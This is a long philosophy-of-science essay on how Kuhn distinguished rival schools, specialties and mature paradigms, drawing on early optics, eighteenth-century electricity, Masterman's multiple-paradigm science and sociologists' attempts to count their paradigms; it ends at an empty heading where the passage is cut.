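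Chang argues that at least five systems of atomic chemistry flourished in the nineteenth century, each with its own aims and methods. That sounds more like a field of several schools than Kuhn's single community. Schummer (2013), reviewing the book that contains Chang's chapter, thinks the clear-cut division into five is exaggerated, and notes that Chang himself calls the systems "contemporary fictions".

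Even if Chang is right about the five systems, they don't show that there were five communities. Chang distinguishes the systems by their aims and methods, which are parts of what Kuhn calls a disciplinary matrix, so using them to count communities would reverse Kuhn's rule of finding the community first. A historian would still have to find out whether the people who used different systems trained separately, wrote to different colleagues and refused each other's results. Chang describes the systems as interacting productively, which suggests that many of their users were not cut off from each other in these ways. But Kuhn's example is less tidy than he makes it sound, because chemists agreed on the measured weights but disagreed for decades about the atomic weights they calculated from them.

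### Four questions for telling the two apart

Rowbottom complains in *Beyond Kuhn* that Kuhn never explains how to tell two versions of one disciplinary matrix from two different matrices. Appealing to the closer resemblance between versions doesn't help, because resemblance comes in degrees and no single change turns a version into a different matrix. Rowbottom also argues that a community may share only part of a matrix. Its members might agree on values and methods while its sub-communities use different exemplars and prefer different theories.

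This is a good objection to counting schools by counting matrices. It does less damage to Kuhn's definition of a school, which also depends on how groups stand towards each other. Four questions about that can be put to any two groups:

- Do they claim the same problems?
- Does one group's success count against the other?
- Do they compete for the same recruits?
- Would each accept a solution by the other?

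Problems are a better guide than the names of subjects. The northerners and southerners both write about the strength of glass, so a historian might ask each group to predict the load at which a particular pane will break. If the southerners reply that their simulation only concerns the force between atoms, the two groups are separate specialties that use the same word. If both groups make predictions and these differ, at least one group is wrong about something that both claim to explain. The claim can also be one-sided, as when the southerners believe they have explained why windows break but the northerners have never heard of them.

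The most informative question is probably whether one group accepts the other's solutions, because Kuhn says that scientists recognise only their professional peers as judges of their work. Chemists who doubted atoms could accept an atomist's analysis of a compound, which is a strong reason to count both as members of one community. The clearest sign of acceptance is that a group stops working on a problem once the other has solved it. A lack of acceptance is harder to interpret, so the historian needs to know the reason for it. Rivals reject a solution because they think it is the wrong kind of answer, but scientists in a neighbouring specialty may have no opinion because they can't follow it.

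Competition for recruits is weaker evidence that two groups are rival schools. Kuhn thought that older schools fade away when a new approach attracts most of the next generation, so rival schools need the same students. But the physics and chemistry departments of any university also compete for students. The competition suggests rivalry only if students who join one group also learn that the other's work is mistaken.

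One group's success can also cause trouble for another group that isn't its rival. Kuhn notes that new instruments, such as the electron microscope, or new laws, such as Maxwell's, may come from one specialty and cause a crisis in another. The specialists in crisis must then revise their own work, but no competitor has taken over their subject. When schools compete, the winners solve problems that the losers were also trying to solve.

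The answers become harder to interpret when people belong to more than one group, as Kuhn expected the ablest scientists to do. Belonging to two schools is harder than belonging to two specialties, because the schools' views conflict, so if many researchers work in both groups, the groups are probably not rivals. But Rowbottom points out that a person can solve a puzzle with a theory they entirely disbelieve, perhaps after setting out to show that it couldn't be done. A historian should therefore check whether the people in both groups use the two approaches on different problems, or on the same problem while expecting only one to be right.

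Groups that share a practical goal but not a subject also give mixed answers. Suppose one group is developing a vaccine against malaria while another breeds mosquitoes that can't carry the parasite. They want the same outcome and compete for the same money. A perfect vaccine would leave the mosquito breeders with little to do, but it would not disprove anything they had said about mosquitoes, and they could accept the vaccine trials without changing their own methods. By Kuhn's definition they are separate specialties. AI alignment is also named after a goal, so its groups could compete in this way without being schools. The malaria researchers would become rivals in Kuhn's sense if they built their work on incompatible accounts of something they both study, such as how the parasite gets from the mosquito into human blood.

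## What Kuhn granted to the schools that exist before consensus

A school is a community, so a historian who has found one can ask what its members share. The label "pre-paradigm period" implied that they do not share a paradigm. This did not fit Kuhn's 1962 definition of a scientific community as a group of people who share a paradigm, because by that definition every school had a paradigm before anyone looked for one. In 1969 Kuhn agreed that schools have paradigms, and he then needed another account of what a field gains when it matures.

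### The wording of the concession

In the Postscript, Kuhn first describes, without mentioning paradigms, how competing schools give way to a consensus. He then corrects himself, writing that historians need not connect this transition with a field's first paradigm, and adding in brackets that he now thinks they should not. The members of every scientific community, including schools, share "the sorts of elements" that his book had grouped together as a paradigm. What changes in the transition is "not the presence of a paradigm but rather its nature".

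Kuhn says that a mature paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution, and guarantees that a really clever scientist will succeed. In his view, normal puzzle-solving research is possible only once a field has such a paradigm.

Kuhn is more explicit in a footnote to "Reflections on my Critics", where he writes that every scientific community has had paradigms all along, "in both senses of the term". One of those senses is the exemplar, so he is committed to the claim that the members of a school have exemplars as well as a shared outlook. He also thought that his earlier mistake had made a paradigm seem "a quasi-mystical entity or property" that, like charisma, transforms whoever catches it. But he denied that the new terminology changed his description of how sciences mature, in which competing schools come first and most of them vanish after some notable achievement.

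Kuhn had already partly made this concession in the preface to his 1962 book, where he admitted that his distinction between the pre-paradigm and post-paradigm periods was much too schematic, and blamed lack of space. He wrote that "something much like a paradigm" guides each of the early schools, that two paradigms can occasionally coexist peacefully in a mature field, and that having a paradigm isn't quite enough to show that a field has matured.

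Kuhn did not say what a school's near-paradigm lacks, but it may be wider recognition. On the previous page of the preface, he defines paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that give a community model problems and solutions. Rival schools don't recognise each other's favourite achievements. If wider recognition is all that a school's achievement lacks, it could be as good a model as any other. But "universally" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose recognition counts. Everyone in the school accepts the achievement, though not everyone in the field does. Once Kuhn had decided to identify communities first, he had little reason to withhold the word "paradigm" from what a school's members all accept.

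### Optics before Newton

Kuhn gives two histories of fields without a consensus in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his book. He wrote them to show what research is like before a field has its first generally accepted paradigm, so he had no reason to exaggerate what the schools had achieved. He also wasn't looking for their exemplars, so his failure to mention one is weak evidence that none existed.

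Kuhn's first example is the study of light. He finds no generally accepted view of the nature of light between remote antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought the eye gave off something that interacted with the medium. Most of these views were versions of Epicurean, Aristotelian or Platonic theory, and Kuhn says each school drew strength from its connection with some larger metaphysics.

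Each school also favoured the phenomena that its theory could best explain, and treated them as "paradigmatic observations". People who believed that the eye sends something out could point to cats, whose eyes seem to shine in the dark, while people who believed that light enters the eye could point to the pain of looking at the sun. Members of a school patched their theory to account for less convenient observations, or left those observations for later.

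The writers on light had no common body of belief to take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and chose fairly freely which experiments to discuss. Many wrote as much to answer the other schools as to investigate light. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, and that Newton drew on concepts, phenomena and techniques from all the schools. But he thinks that together they produced "something less than science".

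Newton's *Opticks* gave eighteenth-century physicists a shared view that light consists of particles, and this gave them specific things to look for. For example, they looked for evidence of the pressure that such particles should exert when they strike a solid body, which early wave theorists had not done.

Kuhn's history covers physical optics, the study of what light is. Later in the chapter, he mentions that geometrical optics, the study of the paths that rays take, was one of the few fields to reach a first paradigm in antiquity. A typical problem in geometrical optics is to find where a ray from a lamp strikes a flat mirror on its way to the eye. Suppose the lamp is a distance *a* from the mirror, the eye is a distance *b* from it, and the two are *d* apart, measured along the mirror. The solution is to imagine a second lamp as far behind the mirror as the real one is in front, and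 draw a straight line from it to the eye. The ray strikes the mirror where this line crosses it, at a distance *ad*/(*a* + *b*) from the point on the mirror nearest the lamp. If *a* = 1 metre, *b* = 2 metres and *d* = 3 metres, that distance is 1 metre.

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria analysed reflection using rays that travel outwards from the eye. About a thousand years later, Ibn al-Haytham argued that light travels into the eye, but he could keep most of the geometry because a ray follows the same line in either direction. People from opposed schools could therefore learn from the same model solution. That solution did not settle what light was, just as the laws of proportion did not settle whether atoms exist.

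### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn looked at what the electricians of the early eighteenth century believed and found no more than a family resemblance among their theories. Those theories all came partly from the mechanical philosophy, which explained nature by particles in motion, and most of the experimenters read one another's books. An analyst with only a citation map might have taken them for a single community.

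The electricians who took attraction as basic left repulsion off their list of things to explain. Chaff that jumps to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but Kuhn notes that almost none of the early surveys of electrical phenomena mention this, because the bounce seemed mechanical. These electricians also put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had discovered in 1729.

In Mizrahi's collection *The Kuhnian Image of Science* (2018), Lydia Patton quotes the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene's view that training gives students access to the region of the phenomenal world on which their community works. This school's region was small and did not include what the chaff did once it bounced.

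The electricians who tried to bottle electricity believed it was a fluid, while their rivals thought it was an "effluvium" that rubbed bodies give off. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring nature at random would have found the Leyden jar, which at least two people developed independently in the 1740s.

The first Leyden jars were glass vessels containing water, with a wire carrying electricity into the water from a machine. Electricians normally put whatever they were electrifying on an insulator to keep the electricity from leaking away. A jar gave its famous shock only if somebody broke this rule, for instance by holding the glass in a bare hand while it charged. The idea that electricity was a fluid had led people to try the experiment, but at first they could not explain why the hand mattered.

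Franklin answered that a charged jar contains no more fluid than an uncharged one. The fluid that the machine adds to the inside drives an equal amount off the outside, through the hand and into the ground, and none passes through the glass. An insulated jar takes little charge because the fluid on its outside has nowhere to go. Anyone who holds a charged jar and touches the wire feels the surplus fluid pass through their body to the outside of the jar.

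Franklin then applied this solution to new cases. Fluid that leaves the outside of one jar should be able to charge another, so he connected the outside of the first to the inside of the second and found that both took a charge. When he poured the water out of a charged jar and refilled it with fresh water, the jar still gave a shock. He concluded that the charge belonged to the glass, and then built a battery from flat panes.

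In his theory, particles of the fluid repel one another and attract ordinary matter. This explained why two bodies with too much fluid push each other apart, but not why two bodies with too little fluid do the same. Kuhn takes this gap as typical, since a theory has to seem better than its competitors to become a paradigm but never explains all the facts.

Electricians still disagreed, but in a different way. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one, and electricians took sides for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could decide between the one-fluid and two-fluid theories, so they treated the two as equivalent and used Franklin's results whichever they preferred. This is close to the peaceful coexistence Kuhn mentioned in his preface. The older schools fared worse. Franklin reported that Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential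 electrician on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil.

### Solved puzzles before puzzle-solving

The concession leaves Kuhn with some statements that are hard to combine:

- Every school has exemplars.
- An exemplar is a solved puzzle that a community uses as a model for solving further ones.
- Normal puzzle-solving becomes possible only when a field matures.

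Kuhn's strict notion of a puzzle adds to the problem. A puzzle must have an assured solution, and he says in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* that a paradigm gives a community its criterion for choosing problems it can assume have solutions. A field without a paradigm would then have no puzzles. Since an exemplar is a solved puzzle, the field would also have no exemplar from which to get its first paradigm.

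Part of the difficulty disappears if a tradition's first exemplar can be the solution to a problem that was not yet a puzzle. When Franklin began, nothing assured him that he could explain the Leyden jar. He explained it while the rival schools still existed, and the later consensus came partly from his explanation. So at least one group, Franklin and his early followers, had an exemplar and was extending it before the field had a consensus. Kuhn can't consistently mean that nobody does this in the early period. He could mean that the field as a whole doesn't work this way yet, or that success doesn't come regularly.

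Franklin's school won, however, and Kuhn's concession also applies to the schools that lost. It could mean that schools have weak exemplars, which suggest research but don't make its success likely. It could mean that a school's members share only the other parts of a disciplinary matrix, such as models and values. Or it could mean that some schools have reliable exemplars for a narrow range of problems.

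If schools have every element of a paradigm except exemplars, the conflict largely disappears, because groups without model solutions could hardly do normal puzzle-solving. The Postscript allows this interpretation, since "the sorts of elements" need not include every sort. But the footnote in the "Reflections" rules it out by attributing paradigms in both senses to schools.

Kindi gives another argument against it. She holds that the two senses belong together because following an exemplar sets rules, and the resulting practice grows into a tradition. If every shared outlook arose this way, a school could not have the outlook without the exemplar. But Kuhn describes another source in *The Route to Normal Science*. He says nobody can interpret a collection of facts without some body of belief, and when the facts don't supply one, it must come from outside, perhaps from a current metaphysics,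 another science, or personal and historical accident.

The optical schools seem to have got their outlooks this way. Kuhn names the philosophies behind them and describes how they chose their favourite observations, but he mentions no solved problem about the nature of light that later members used as a model. The best model solutions in ancient optics were geometrical, and opposed schools could share them. The schools divided mainly over metaphysics. So Kuhn's own evidence on optics fits the interpretation without exemplars better than it fits his footnote.

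Electricity is harder to fit to it. The believers in an electrical fluid shared a model, in Kuhn's sense of a preferred analogy, and thinking of electricity as something like water might have been enough to make them try to collect it in a bottle. But electricians who studied conduction had also solved problems. Gray had carried electricity along several hundred feet of thread by hanging the thread from silk. When the silk broke and he replaced it with equally thin brass wire, the experiment failed, so he concluded that the material of the support mattered and not its thickness. Other electricians learned from this how to lead electricity to a distant body, and used the method with longer lines and other materials.

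This exemplar may have been weak or just narrow, and a school's work would show the difference. Members who learn from a weak exemplar will often fail on problems that look just like it, while those who learn from a reliable but narrow one will usually solve such problems and get stuck on others. Electricians who copied Gray's arrangement could generally make it work, but it didn't help them explain why electrified bodies repel each other, so it looks narrow. With the Leyden jar, the same experience misled them on what seemed to be a similar problem. They had learned to keep electricity in a body by insulating it, and the jar worked only when they didn't. One could call the exemplar weak for that reason, or say that the jar lay outside its range and nobody could yet see where the range ended. The electricians themselves probably could not have told which it was.

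Kuhn's 1962 wording suggests that schools before consensus had weak paradigms rather than none. He allows for research without paradigms, "or at least without any so unequivocal and so binding" as the great classics of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging a proposed solution. Gray's lines could do all of this for people who studied conduction, but they could not set a standard for an electrician who thought conduction unimportant. This is one clear sense in which a school's exemplar is less binding than Franklin's later was.

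An experiment does not become an exemplar just because it is famous and many people repeat it. Kindi points out that Kuhn contrasted scientific paradigms with the model verbs in a Latin grammar. A student who knows *amo, amas, amat* can produce *laudo, laudas, laudat* mechanically, and another verb would have served as well. Kuhn preferred to compare paradigms to precedents in common law, which judges develop by applying them to different cases. When Nollet discharged a Leyden jar through 180 royal guards in 1746, he was repeating the old experiment with more people. Franklin's row of jars was more like a precedent, because he had to work out what his earlier solution implied for a new arrangement. A historian who wants to credit a losing school with an exemplar should look for work that extends an earlier solution in this way.

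On Patton's stricter reading of the 1962 book, a paradigm is an achievement that becomes a textbook, from which newcomers learn to reproduce the work before they extend it. Few schools would have a paradigm by this standard, since their writers kept starting again from first principles. But Franklin's own book would also have failed it in the year it appeared. The standard identifies exemplars that have lasted, so it is of little use in a field where nobody knows yet which ones will.

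The electricians therefore fit the interpretation that some schools have narrow exemplars, and the optical writers mostly don't. Kuhn made his concession for all schools, but his two cases support it only for some. They also suggest that some puzzle-solving goes on before a field matures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a school can make progress of its own, though with difficulty, because its members spend so much energy arguing with other schools about fundamentals.

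This makes it less clear what Kuhn meant by a change in a paradigm's "nature". He says in the 1962 chapter that the fluid theory suggested to its own subgroup which experiments were worth doing, and that Franklin's theory later did the same for all electricians, far more effectively. Kuhn gives two reasons for this. Electricians no longer had to keep restating fundamentals to other schools, and they were confident enough to take on more exact and demanding work. Both reasons concern the electricians rather than the theory. Franklin's account of the jar did not change when his last serious rival gave in. So the change was partly in the paradigm's standing and partly in its reach, since Franklin and his immediate successors could deal about equally well with nearly all the known effects, which no earlier school could do.

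### Whether a paradigm that every group has explains anything

Kuhn had introduced paradigms to explain why social scientists argued about fundamentals and physicists seldom did. If the social scientists' schools have paradigms too, having one can't by itself explain the difference.

People doubted that the word "paradigm" could explain much well before Kuhn's concession. In a June 1961 letter quoted by Kindi, James Conant, who had introduced Kuhn to the history of science, warned him that readmight dismiss him as a man who used the word as "a magic verbal wand to explain everything". Shapere complained, in a passage reproduced in *T.S. Kuhn*, that Kuhn had inflated the term until it was too mysterious to help explain anything. Both worried that the term was vague. The concession adds a separate problem, because even a perfectly clear term cannot explain a difference between two groups if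 it applies equally to both.

Kuhn gives the objection more support in the "Reflections". He says that philosophy and the arts also have traditions, with periods of normal practice between revolutions, but don't progress the way the established sciences do. So having a tradition can't explain the difference either.

One reply is that physicists argue less than psychologists because they have one paradigm and the psychologists have several, so the number of paradigms explains a difference that their presence can't. If each school has its own paradigm, its members should agree with one another about fundamentals and quarrel with outsiders. That prediction would be false if a historian identified a school by its training and correspondence and found its members arguing about fundamentals as much among themselves as with anybody else.

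The reply works better for exemplars than for disciplinary matrices. Kuhn defines a matrix as whatever explains a community's agreement, so any group that agrees has one by definition. An exemplar is a particular solved problem, so a historian can check whether a group has one.

Having only one school can't be all that makes a field mature, or a field could mature by suppressing the others. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, describes social scientists who had drawn almost this lesson from Kuhn. They proposed to restrict criticism, reduce the number of comprehensive theories to one, and make restless colleagues conform. Kuhn replied that anyone who hoped to improve a field by first legislating agreement and then solving puzzles had badly misunderstood him. He offered no way to turn such a field into a science, doubted that one existed, and wrote that maturity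 "comes most surely to those who know how to wait".

So the explanation also has to refer to the kind of paradigm a field has, and here Kuhn risks another circular argument. He says that the mature kind guarantees success to clever scientists. If the success of those scientists is the only sign of a mature paradigm, then the paradigm explains their success no better than a "sleep-inducing power" explains why opium makes people sleep. The historian needs a way to recognise the mature kind beforehand. Franklin's account of the jar suggests what to look for, because electricians could use it to predict the results of arrangements that nobody had tried. Kuhn's conditions of maturity are an attempt at a general answer, although he admitted that they amount to a description of a good scientific theory.

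### Taking courage from a paradigm

Kuhn ends his correction in the Postscript with the slightly barbed remark that he expects the change to disappoint only readers who had "taken courage" from finding a paradigm in their own field or school. He had reason to think such readers existed, since his book was popular with social scientists and seemed to offer them a test of whether their fields had become mature sciences.

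The imagined southerners, who model their research on a celebrated simulation of glass, could have used the test to conclude that they had a paradigm and were therefore doing mature science. Their evidence would have been the simulation, the students who learn from it and the papers that build on it. After 1969 the same evidence shows only that they are a community with an exemplar, which can also be true of a school with no future.

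They would learn more by watching one of them try something new. Suppose a southerner simulates another kind of glass and gets the wrong breaking load. If colleagues can usually find the mistake, and the corrected simulation then gives the right load, the work they are copying functions roughly as Kuhn expects a mature paradigm to. If they can't tell whether to blame the program, their assumptions about atoms or the researcher, they have a model to copy but can't be sure that copying it well will lead to a solution.

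The mistake matters because Kuhn gave different advice to mature and immature fields. He thought scientists with a mature paradigm should mostly stop criticising their foundations and work on its puzzles. For fields without one, which he called proto-sciences, he thought the constant criticism recommended by the philosopher Karl Popper was the best available strategy, though it would not by itself bring the steady progress of physics. His examples of proto-sciences included chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his own day. Members of a school who mistook its paradigm for a mature one would stop examining their foundations too soon.

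## Judging whether a field has no paradigm, several, or one

Some immature fields have no model solutions. In others, several groups solve problems quite well but can't agree on what they are studying. Kuhn had no separate names for these situations. In the essay she finished in 1966 for the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Masterman argued that his account of early science was confused because he failed to distinguish what she called non-paradigm, multiple-paradigm and dual-paradigm science.

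### Masterman's three states

*Non-paradigm science* is what people do when they first start thinking about some aspect of the world. Because all facts seem equally relevant, they collect whatever facts are easy to reach and interpret them in metaphysical or fanciful ways, without making progress. Masterman thought this was barely distinguishable from philosophy. The early writers on the nature of light fit her description fairly well.

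A *multiple-paradigm science* has too many paradigms. Masterman's examples were the psychological, social and information sciences of her day. Each paradigm is a technique that defines a sub-field, and researchers there can make steady progress on its puzzles, sometimes with quite advanced technology. But each sub-field is narrower and more trivial than the subject they had hoped to understand, and the techniques give conflicting definitions of the same thing. So researchers keep arguing about fundamentals and make progress only within their sub-fields.

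Psychologists studying fear, for example, can ask people how frightened they are, record their heart rates, or measure how close they will go to a live snake. These measures often disagree. A person can report terror and still walk up to the snake. Researchers could refine any one measure for years without learning how it relates to the others, or which of them, if any, measures what people mean by fear.

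Masterman says this state ends when somebody invents a deeper, though cruder, paradigm that gives a more central insight into the field. The shallower paradigms then collapse or become attached to the new one.

*Dual-paradigm science* occurs during a crisis, when two paradigms compete for a field that used to have one. In 1818, for example, Augustin Fresnel challenged the established particle theory of light by submitting a wave theory for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. Poisson, a judge who preferred the particle theory, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. Kuhn says in the Postscript that a new group can usually produce a few such results early on that its opponents understand but can't explain in their own terms. A few scientists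 find them decisive, especially those just entering the profession, but most need more persuading.

### Imitation without insight

Masterman's own test for science was whether normal science had set in anywhere in the field. She saw the obvious objection that it can set in too early, if researchers follow a fashion and copy one another without checking that their model fits the field. She thought this *premature normal science* was common in the newer sciences, especially where computers could give "a spurious impression of genuine scientific efficiency". She knew computer-based research firsthand from her work on machine translation.

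In premature normal science, researchers have a trick or picture but lack the insight that it applies to their field. Her best example of a picture that did apply is the genetic code, in which biologists describe genes as if they were language, with letters, words and punctuation.

This picture raised the testable question of how many letters are in a word. DNA has four kinds of letter, and cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid. There are only 4² = 16 possible two-letter words, which is too few, but there are 4³ = 64 three-letter words, which is enough. In 1961 Francis Crick, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues studied mutations that add a letter to a gene of a phage. One or two added letters ruined the gene, but a third often restored it. This is what we would expect if the cell reads the letters in threes from a fixed starting point, since after three added letters the rest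 of the message is again divided into the right words. The experiment could easily have turned out otherwise, which would have cast doubt on the picture.

Researchers who copy a technique prematurely may never run such a test. For instance, a computer program that sorts people into personality types will produce types from almost any set of questionnaires, so its output is no evidence that the types exist. A hundred papers that use the program add very little evidence if nobody has checked whether the types predict anything else.

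Masterman considered such work bad science rather than bad philosophy, and hoped that it would eventually collapse or fail to yield results. Her historical example was astrology, which the philosopher John Watkins had said was in some ways very like normal science. But astrologers kept working for well over a thousand years, so waiting for a collapse is a weak test.

### Four conditions of maturity

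Kuhn's conditions of maturity, in the "Reflections", are a better test. The fields he called proto-sciences, such as the study of heredity before the mid-nineteenth century, produced testable conclusions but made no clear progress. Testability, Popper's criterion for a science, is therefore not enough for maturity.

Kuhn limits his conditions to fields that aim to explain some range of natural phenomena in detail, so they may not suit a field that mainly aims to build something. He says that such a field matures when it acquires theory and technique that meet all four:

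- Work in the field produces concrete predictions about some range of phenomena.
- For some interesting class of those phenomena, the predictions consistently succeed.
- A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to make them more precise and extend them.
- Improving the predictions is a challenge that sometimes demands the greatest talent.

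He illustrates consistent success by comparing Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the earth at rest near the centre of the universe, with the astrology that accompanied it. Astronomers always predicted the positions of the planets to within a recognised margin of error. Astrologers may often have been right, but they could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true, except those about the tides and the average menstrual cycle.

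Ptolemy's account of the sun shows how a theory can also guide improvement. If the sun moved at a constant speed around a circle with the earth at its centre, every season would last a quarter of a year, or about 91.3 days. Ptolemy, following the astronomer Hipparchus, took spring to last 94½ days and summer 92½. To fit these lengths, he kept the circle and the constant speed but placed the earth away from the centre.

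The lengths of the seasons determine how far away. The sun covers 360° in 365¼ days, so it covers about 93.1° in spring and 91.2° in summer, or 184.3° in the two together. This is 4.3° more than half the circle. The line that joins the two equinoxes, which passes through the earth, must therefore miss the centre by sin 2.15°, or 0.038 of the radius. By similar reasoning, the line that joins the solstices misses it by sin 0.98°, or 0.017. The two lines cross at right angles at the earth, so the earth's distance from the centre is

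√(0.038² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.042,

or about one twenty-fourth of the radius.

An astronomer who found the sun slightly away from its predicted position knew what to check, because the prediction depended on a few measured quantities. An astrologer whose forecast failed could blame an inaccurate time of birth or a neglected planet, but had no good way to tell which was at fault. Kuhn's conditions identify a field with a workable way of doing research, even if its theory is false, as Ptolemy's was about the earth.

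They also help detect premature normal science before it collapses. Researchers who merely copy one another can publish many papers, but they will struggle to predict which new problems their method will solve. The test is imprecise because Kuhn does not say how much success counts as consistent or which phenomena count as interesting.

### Whether a sub-field can mature first

Masterman and Kuhn disagree about when normal puzzle-solving can begin. Masterman says researchers in a sub-field can do it while the wider field still argues about fundamentals. In the Postscript, Kuhn says it depends on the transition to a mature paradigm. He adds in the "Reflections" that a theory that meets his conditions gives scientists, for the first time, an alternative to criticism "which is not merely aping what has gone before". That seems to leave researchers in an immature field with only criticism or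 imitation.

Masterman answers that multiple-paradigm science is full science by Kuhn's own criteria, provided one applies them to each sub-field separately. Kuhn had some reason to accept this, because his conditions require success with only some interesting class of phenomena, and he thought that groups of about a hundred specialists produced most scientific knowledge. For example, if the researchers who record heart rates can reliably predict how a threat will change them, and have a theory of why, they have a small mature science, whatever the state of psychology as a whole.

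The researchers who measure heart rates set out to explain fear. If they now claim only to explain heart rates, they are a separate specialty, and their success is consistent with Kuhn's view. If they claim that fear consists of a racing heart, and the researchers who use questionnaires deny it, the two groups are rival schools. A school that solved its puzzles reliably during such a dispute would be a counterexample to Kuhn's Postscript. Treating each sub-field as a field therefore removes the conflict with Kuhn's view for specialties but not for schools.

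A defender of Kuhn could also use it as an excuse, by reclassifying every successful school as a separate specialty. Deciding whether groups are rivals before judging their success would prevent this. The electricians who extended Gray's experiments on conduction succeeded while they still had rivals, which favours Masterman's view.

### How sociologists counted their paradigms

Sociologists eagerly took up Masterman's idea in the 1970s. In *El mito de la sociología como «ciencia multiparadigmática»*, Noguera (2010) traces the now common belief that sociology is by nature a "multiparadigm" science back to her.

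The best-known version is George Ritzer's book *Sociology: A Multiple Paradigm Science* (1975). According to the definition reproduced in UMD's *Paradigms*, a University of Minnesota Duluth course page, Ritzer regarded a paradigm as "the broadest unit of consensus within a science". It includes an image of the subject, theories, methods and an exemplar. Ritzer (1978), in *Reflections on the Paradigmatic Status of Sociology*, describes three paradigms that dominated sociology:

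| Paradigm | Subject | Exemplar | Main theories | Preferred methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social facts | large social structures | the work of Émile Durkheim | structural functionalism, conflict theory | interviews, questionnaires, historical comparison |
| Social definition | how people interpret situations and act on them | Max Weber's work on social action | action theory, symbolic interactionism, phenomenology, ethnomethodology | observation |
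| Social behaviour | behaviour and what reinforces it | the work of B. F. Skinner | behavioural sociology, exchange theory | experiments |

Structural functionalists explain institutions by how they help hold a society together, while conflict theorists emphasise struggles between groups. Ethnomethodologists study the methods by which people make sense of everyday life.

Other sociologists arrived at different lists. Robert Friedrichs divided the field by how sociologists saw themselves, into "priests" who wanted a value-free science and "prophets" who wanted to criticise society. Michael Carroll described a paradigm based on analysis of variance, a statistical technique. Andrew Effrat listed eight paradigms, including Marxism, Freudianism and symbolic interactionism. Effrat admitted that sociology would be pre-paradigmatic if Kuhn's concept were used strictly, and then chose to use it more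 loosely.

The sociologists Eckberg and Hill list twelve such schemes, which they say divide sociology in at least ten fundamentally different ways (*Koncept paradigme i sociologija*, 1988, a Croatian translation of their 1979 English article). They argue that most of the supposed paradigms are only broad perspectives. A theorist can invent perspectives at will by choosing which ideas to emphasise, but a paradigm in Kuhn's sense also needs a community that uses a concrete solution to solve further problems.

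It is easy to produce paradigms without looking for communities. *Classifications of Sociological Paradigms* (Apostol and Asiminei, 2025) describes how Gibson Burrell and Gareth Morgan sorted theories by asking whether they treat society as objective or subjective, and whether they emphasise order or radical change. The two questions have four combinations of answers, which gave Burrell and Morgan four paradigms. A third question with two possible answers would have given them eight, and ten such questions in all would have given 1,024, whether or not anybody worked in most of them.

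Paradigms defined by opposite answers are also bound to be incompatible. Hassan and Mingers (2018), in *Reinterpreting the Kuhnian paradigm in information systems*, blame this use of the word for decades of unnecessary "paradigm wars" in the study of organisations. They point out that Burrell and Morgan admitted they had not based their scheme on Kuhn's concept. Burrell and Morgan had the practical aim of making room for other approaches when functionalism dominated their field. But once researchers call a philosophy of knowledge a paradigm, they can bring about a "paradigm shift" just by changing their research methods. Hassan and Mingers recommend going back to exemplars.

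### What Ritzer's scheme leaves out

Eckberg and Hill credit Ritzer with distinguishing exemplars from disciplinary matrices, which they had seen no other sociological theorist do clearly, but they complain that he then ignored the distinction. His definition also has a problem of scale. It makes a paradigm the broadest thing on which a science agrees, but also says that a paradigm distinguishes one scientific community or sub-community from another. Something on which a whole science agrees can hardly distinguish the small groups within it.

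Sociologists also disagreed about where to draw the borders between Ritzer's paradigms. He put structural functionalism and conflict theory in one paradigm, while several others on Eckberg and Hill's list treated them as rivals. The sociologist William Snizek tested Ritzer's claims about methods and found that interviews and questionnaires were the main method in all three paradigms. Ritzer replied that the study had flaws and that the result, if it held up, would reflect convenience. He would still expect each group to use its preferred method more often than the other groups did. This is a much weaker claim, and even if it is true, sociologists could prefer the same method without modelling their work on the same solved problem.

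The exemplars are the weakest part of Ritzer's scheme, because a famous author's whole body of work is not a solved problem. Durkheim's *Suicide* is a better candidate, because it explains differences in suicide rates by how closely groups bind their members together. But Ritzer would still have to show that researchers in the social facts paradigm learn from a particular solution how to tackle new problems.

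Mullins's 1973 study came closest to following Kuhn's community-first rule. Mullins, who had earlier mapped the phage group, used ties between sociologists, along with a good deal of intuition, to identify eight "theory groups". Eckberg and Hill say these groups did not match the other lists in any simple way. They regard social ties as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a paradigm, because people can form a close group without sharing a model solution. Mullins himself thought sociology was less tightly organised than the natural sciences.

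Eckberg and Hill conclude that any paradigm in sociology must belong to a particular area of research rather than to the whole discipline. A community of researchers must use it both to generate puzzles and to solve them. They found little research that met these conditions. Many studies were not modeled on earlier ones, or followed a line of work that soon died out. Sociologists with different perspectives argued over important problems but never solved them.

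Research on status attainment, which asks how people come to have jobs of higher or lower standing, is a possible exception. Two anonymous reviewers of Eckberg and Hill's article suggested it, but the authors declined to judge the case. The model study is *The American Occupational Structure* (1967), by Peter Blau and Otis Dudley Duncan. They estimated how strongly the status of a father's job affected that of his son's, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The direct effect was about 0.12. To find the indirect effects, they multiplied the strengths of the links along each route:

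- through the son's schooling: 0.28 × 0.39 ≈ 0.11;
- through his first job: 0.22 × 0.28 ≈ 0.06;
- through his schooling and then his first job: 0.28 × 0.44 × 0.28 ≈ 0.03.

The father's total influence is about 0.32, so nearly two-thirds of it worked through schooling and the first job. Other researchers adapted the method to new cases, for example by adding a young person's ambitions as another link. This analysis is a much better candidate for an exemplar than anything in Ritzer's table.

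### A tradition whose model may not hold

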